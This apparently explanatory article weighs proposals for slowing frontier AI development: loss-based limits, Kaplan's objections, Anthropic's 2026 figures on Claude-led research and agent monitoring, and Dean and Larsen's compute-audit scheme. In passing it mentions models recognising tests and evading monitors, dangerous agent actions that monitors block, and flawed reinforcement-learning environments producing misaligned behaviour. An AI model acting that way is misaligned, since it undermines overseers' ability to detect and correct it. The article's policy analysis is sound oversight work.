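Pachocki prefers loss as a measure because he thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, whether humans or AIs do the research. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones, and expects models to become harder to audit and better at recognising tests. He wants developers to adopt "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

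Kaplan describes this as something companies could do individually. Competition law may partly explain the wording, since companies can more easily defend following a published standard than making a private pact.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss stops at pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well, and this can greatly improve a model without changing the loss of the base model underneath. He makes the point with OpenAI's own losses and AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Faisal gives the figures:

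| Model | Loss on OpenAI's test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. A low loss therefore suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too.

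Kaplan's two other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he thinks a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as good. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

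A limit would also change how far a published loss can be trusted. A company that wants to impress investors now has reason to report a low loss, but a limit would give it reason to report a high one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a company could easily raise its loss while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures would be even easier to game, although a company could deliberately sabotage its result on one dataset.

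Kaplan would have companies track loss, the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants auditors inside the companies to check these figures for models that outsiders can't use. This would cover o3, but capability scores are hard to compare, much as losses are. *Epoch AI*, an online reference page, says that Anthropic's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and that its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Readers can't check scores on private benchmarks, just as they can't check a loss measured on OpenAI's private code.

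Outsiders can test a finished model once it is on sale, but they usually can't measure its loss because companies don't release the base model.

### Publishing totals

Stein-Perlman objects that under a limit on finished models, a company could keep accumulating better algorithms while it waited, so he would rather limit the research itself. Outsiders would then need to know how much research a company was doing and how, which is close to what companies most want to hide. One solution is to publish totals and keep the details private.

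In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic wanted to give the public and governments a better view of the pace of development while the world considers slowing it.

The figure that attracted most attention was the 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", reported in Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Leading means that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the share rose from below 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, and that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the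 work but did none of it entirely alone.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Rivals learn that handing research to AI is working well at Anthropic, but not which tasks it hands over or how. Outsiders can't see the tasks either, so they can't tell whether Claude leads the most difficult quarter of the work or the most routine quarter. They also have to trust that one version of Claude judged another fairly.

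The oversight figures are harder to interpret. In August, Anthropic's live monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents, or a little over 21,000. The agents attempted about 24,000 dangerous actions if the system catches 90 per cent of them, but more than 200,000 if it catches 10 per cent. To estimate the true number, readers would need to know how often the system catches dangerous actions planted as a test. A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

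Anthropic reported how it divided its compute during a single week in July. It warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean little effort. A single week is also a small sample, and a company could choose a week that makes it look good.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter version of the compute measurement. A company would log every job on its chips, with the time, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also log the code and data. It would convert its use of different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into categories. The most important category is capabilities research, which includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also helps safety. The company would publish each category's share of its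 compute, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

In one hypothetical example, a company with no limits uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research and 19 per cent to serve customers. Another 2 per cent serves customers but also produces text that the company trains on, so 66 per cent in total helps improve its models. Safeguards and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle. A company that had agreed to slow down might cut the share that improves its models to 20 per cent and raise the share that serves customers to 51 per cent.

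| | Anthropic's September measurements | Dean and Larsen's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | AI's share of research; rates of blocked and flagged actions; one week's division of compute | Regular figures for the division of compute, with an estimate of the error |
| What stays private | Research tasks and agent transcripts | Job logs, code, datasets and transcripts |
| Who sorts the work | Claude, for the research figures | AI and people at the company |
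| Who checks | Evaluators inside Anthropic, as planned in September | An outside auditor |

Shares of compute reveal less than totals, since a rival that learns that a company spends 64 per cent on capabilities research still doesn't know how many chips it has. The company would also describe about 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. A rival would gain least from reading about these projects, but they are also where a company would hide research it didn't want to declare. If 10 per cent of the compute in this category really went to capabilities research, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that the sample included at least one mislabelled project, though someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

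Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. A company might run research on computers it hadn't declared, for example, or label capabilities research as something else. Staff could do this without the chief executive's knowledge. Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosure part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later to make it in financial reports or under some other law with real penalties, so that executives have good reason to check the figures themselves.

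With additional auditing measures, they estimate that the remaining error could be about 6 per cent, even if a company tried hard to cheat. How good this is depends on what the 6 per cent refers to. If a company reports 20 per cent for capabilities research and the error is 6 per cent of that figure, the true share is at most about 21 per cent. If the error is 6 per cent of all the company's compute, the true share could be 26 per cent, almost a third more than the company declared.

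To achieve this accuracy, auditors would need to inspect code, datasets and records of experiments, though they couldn't read everything. No transcripts exist for customers with zero data retention, so auditors would have to use other records to classify the compute those customers use.
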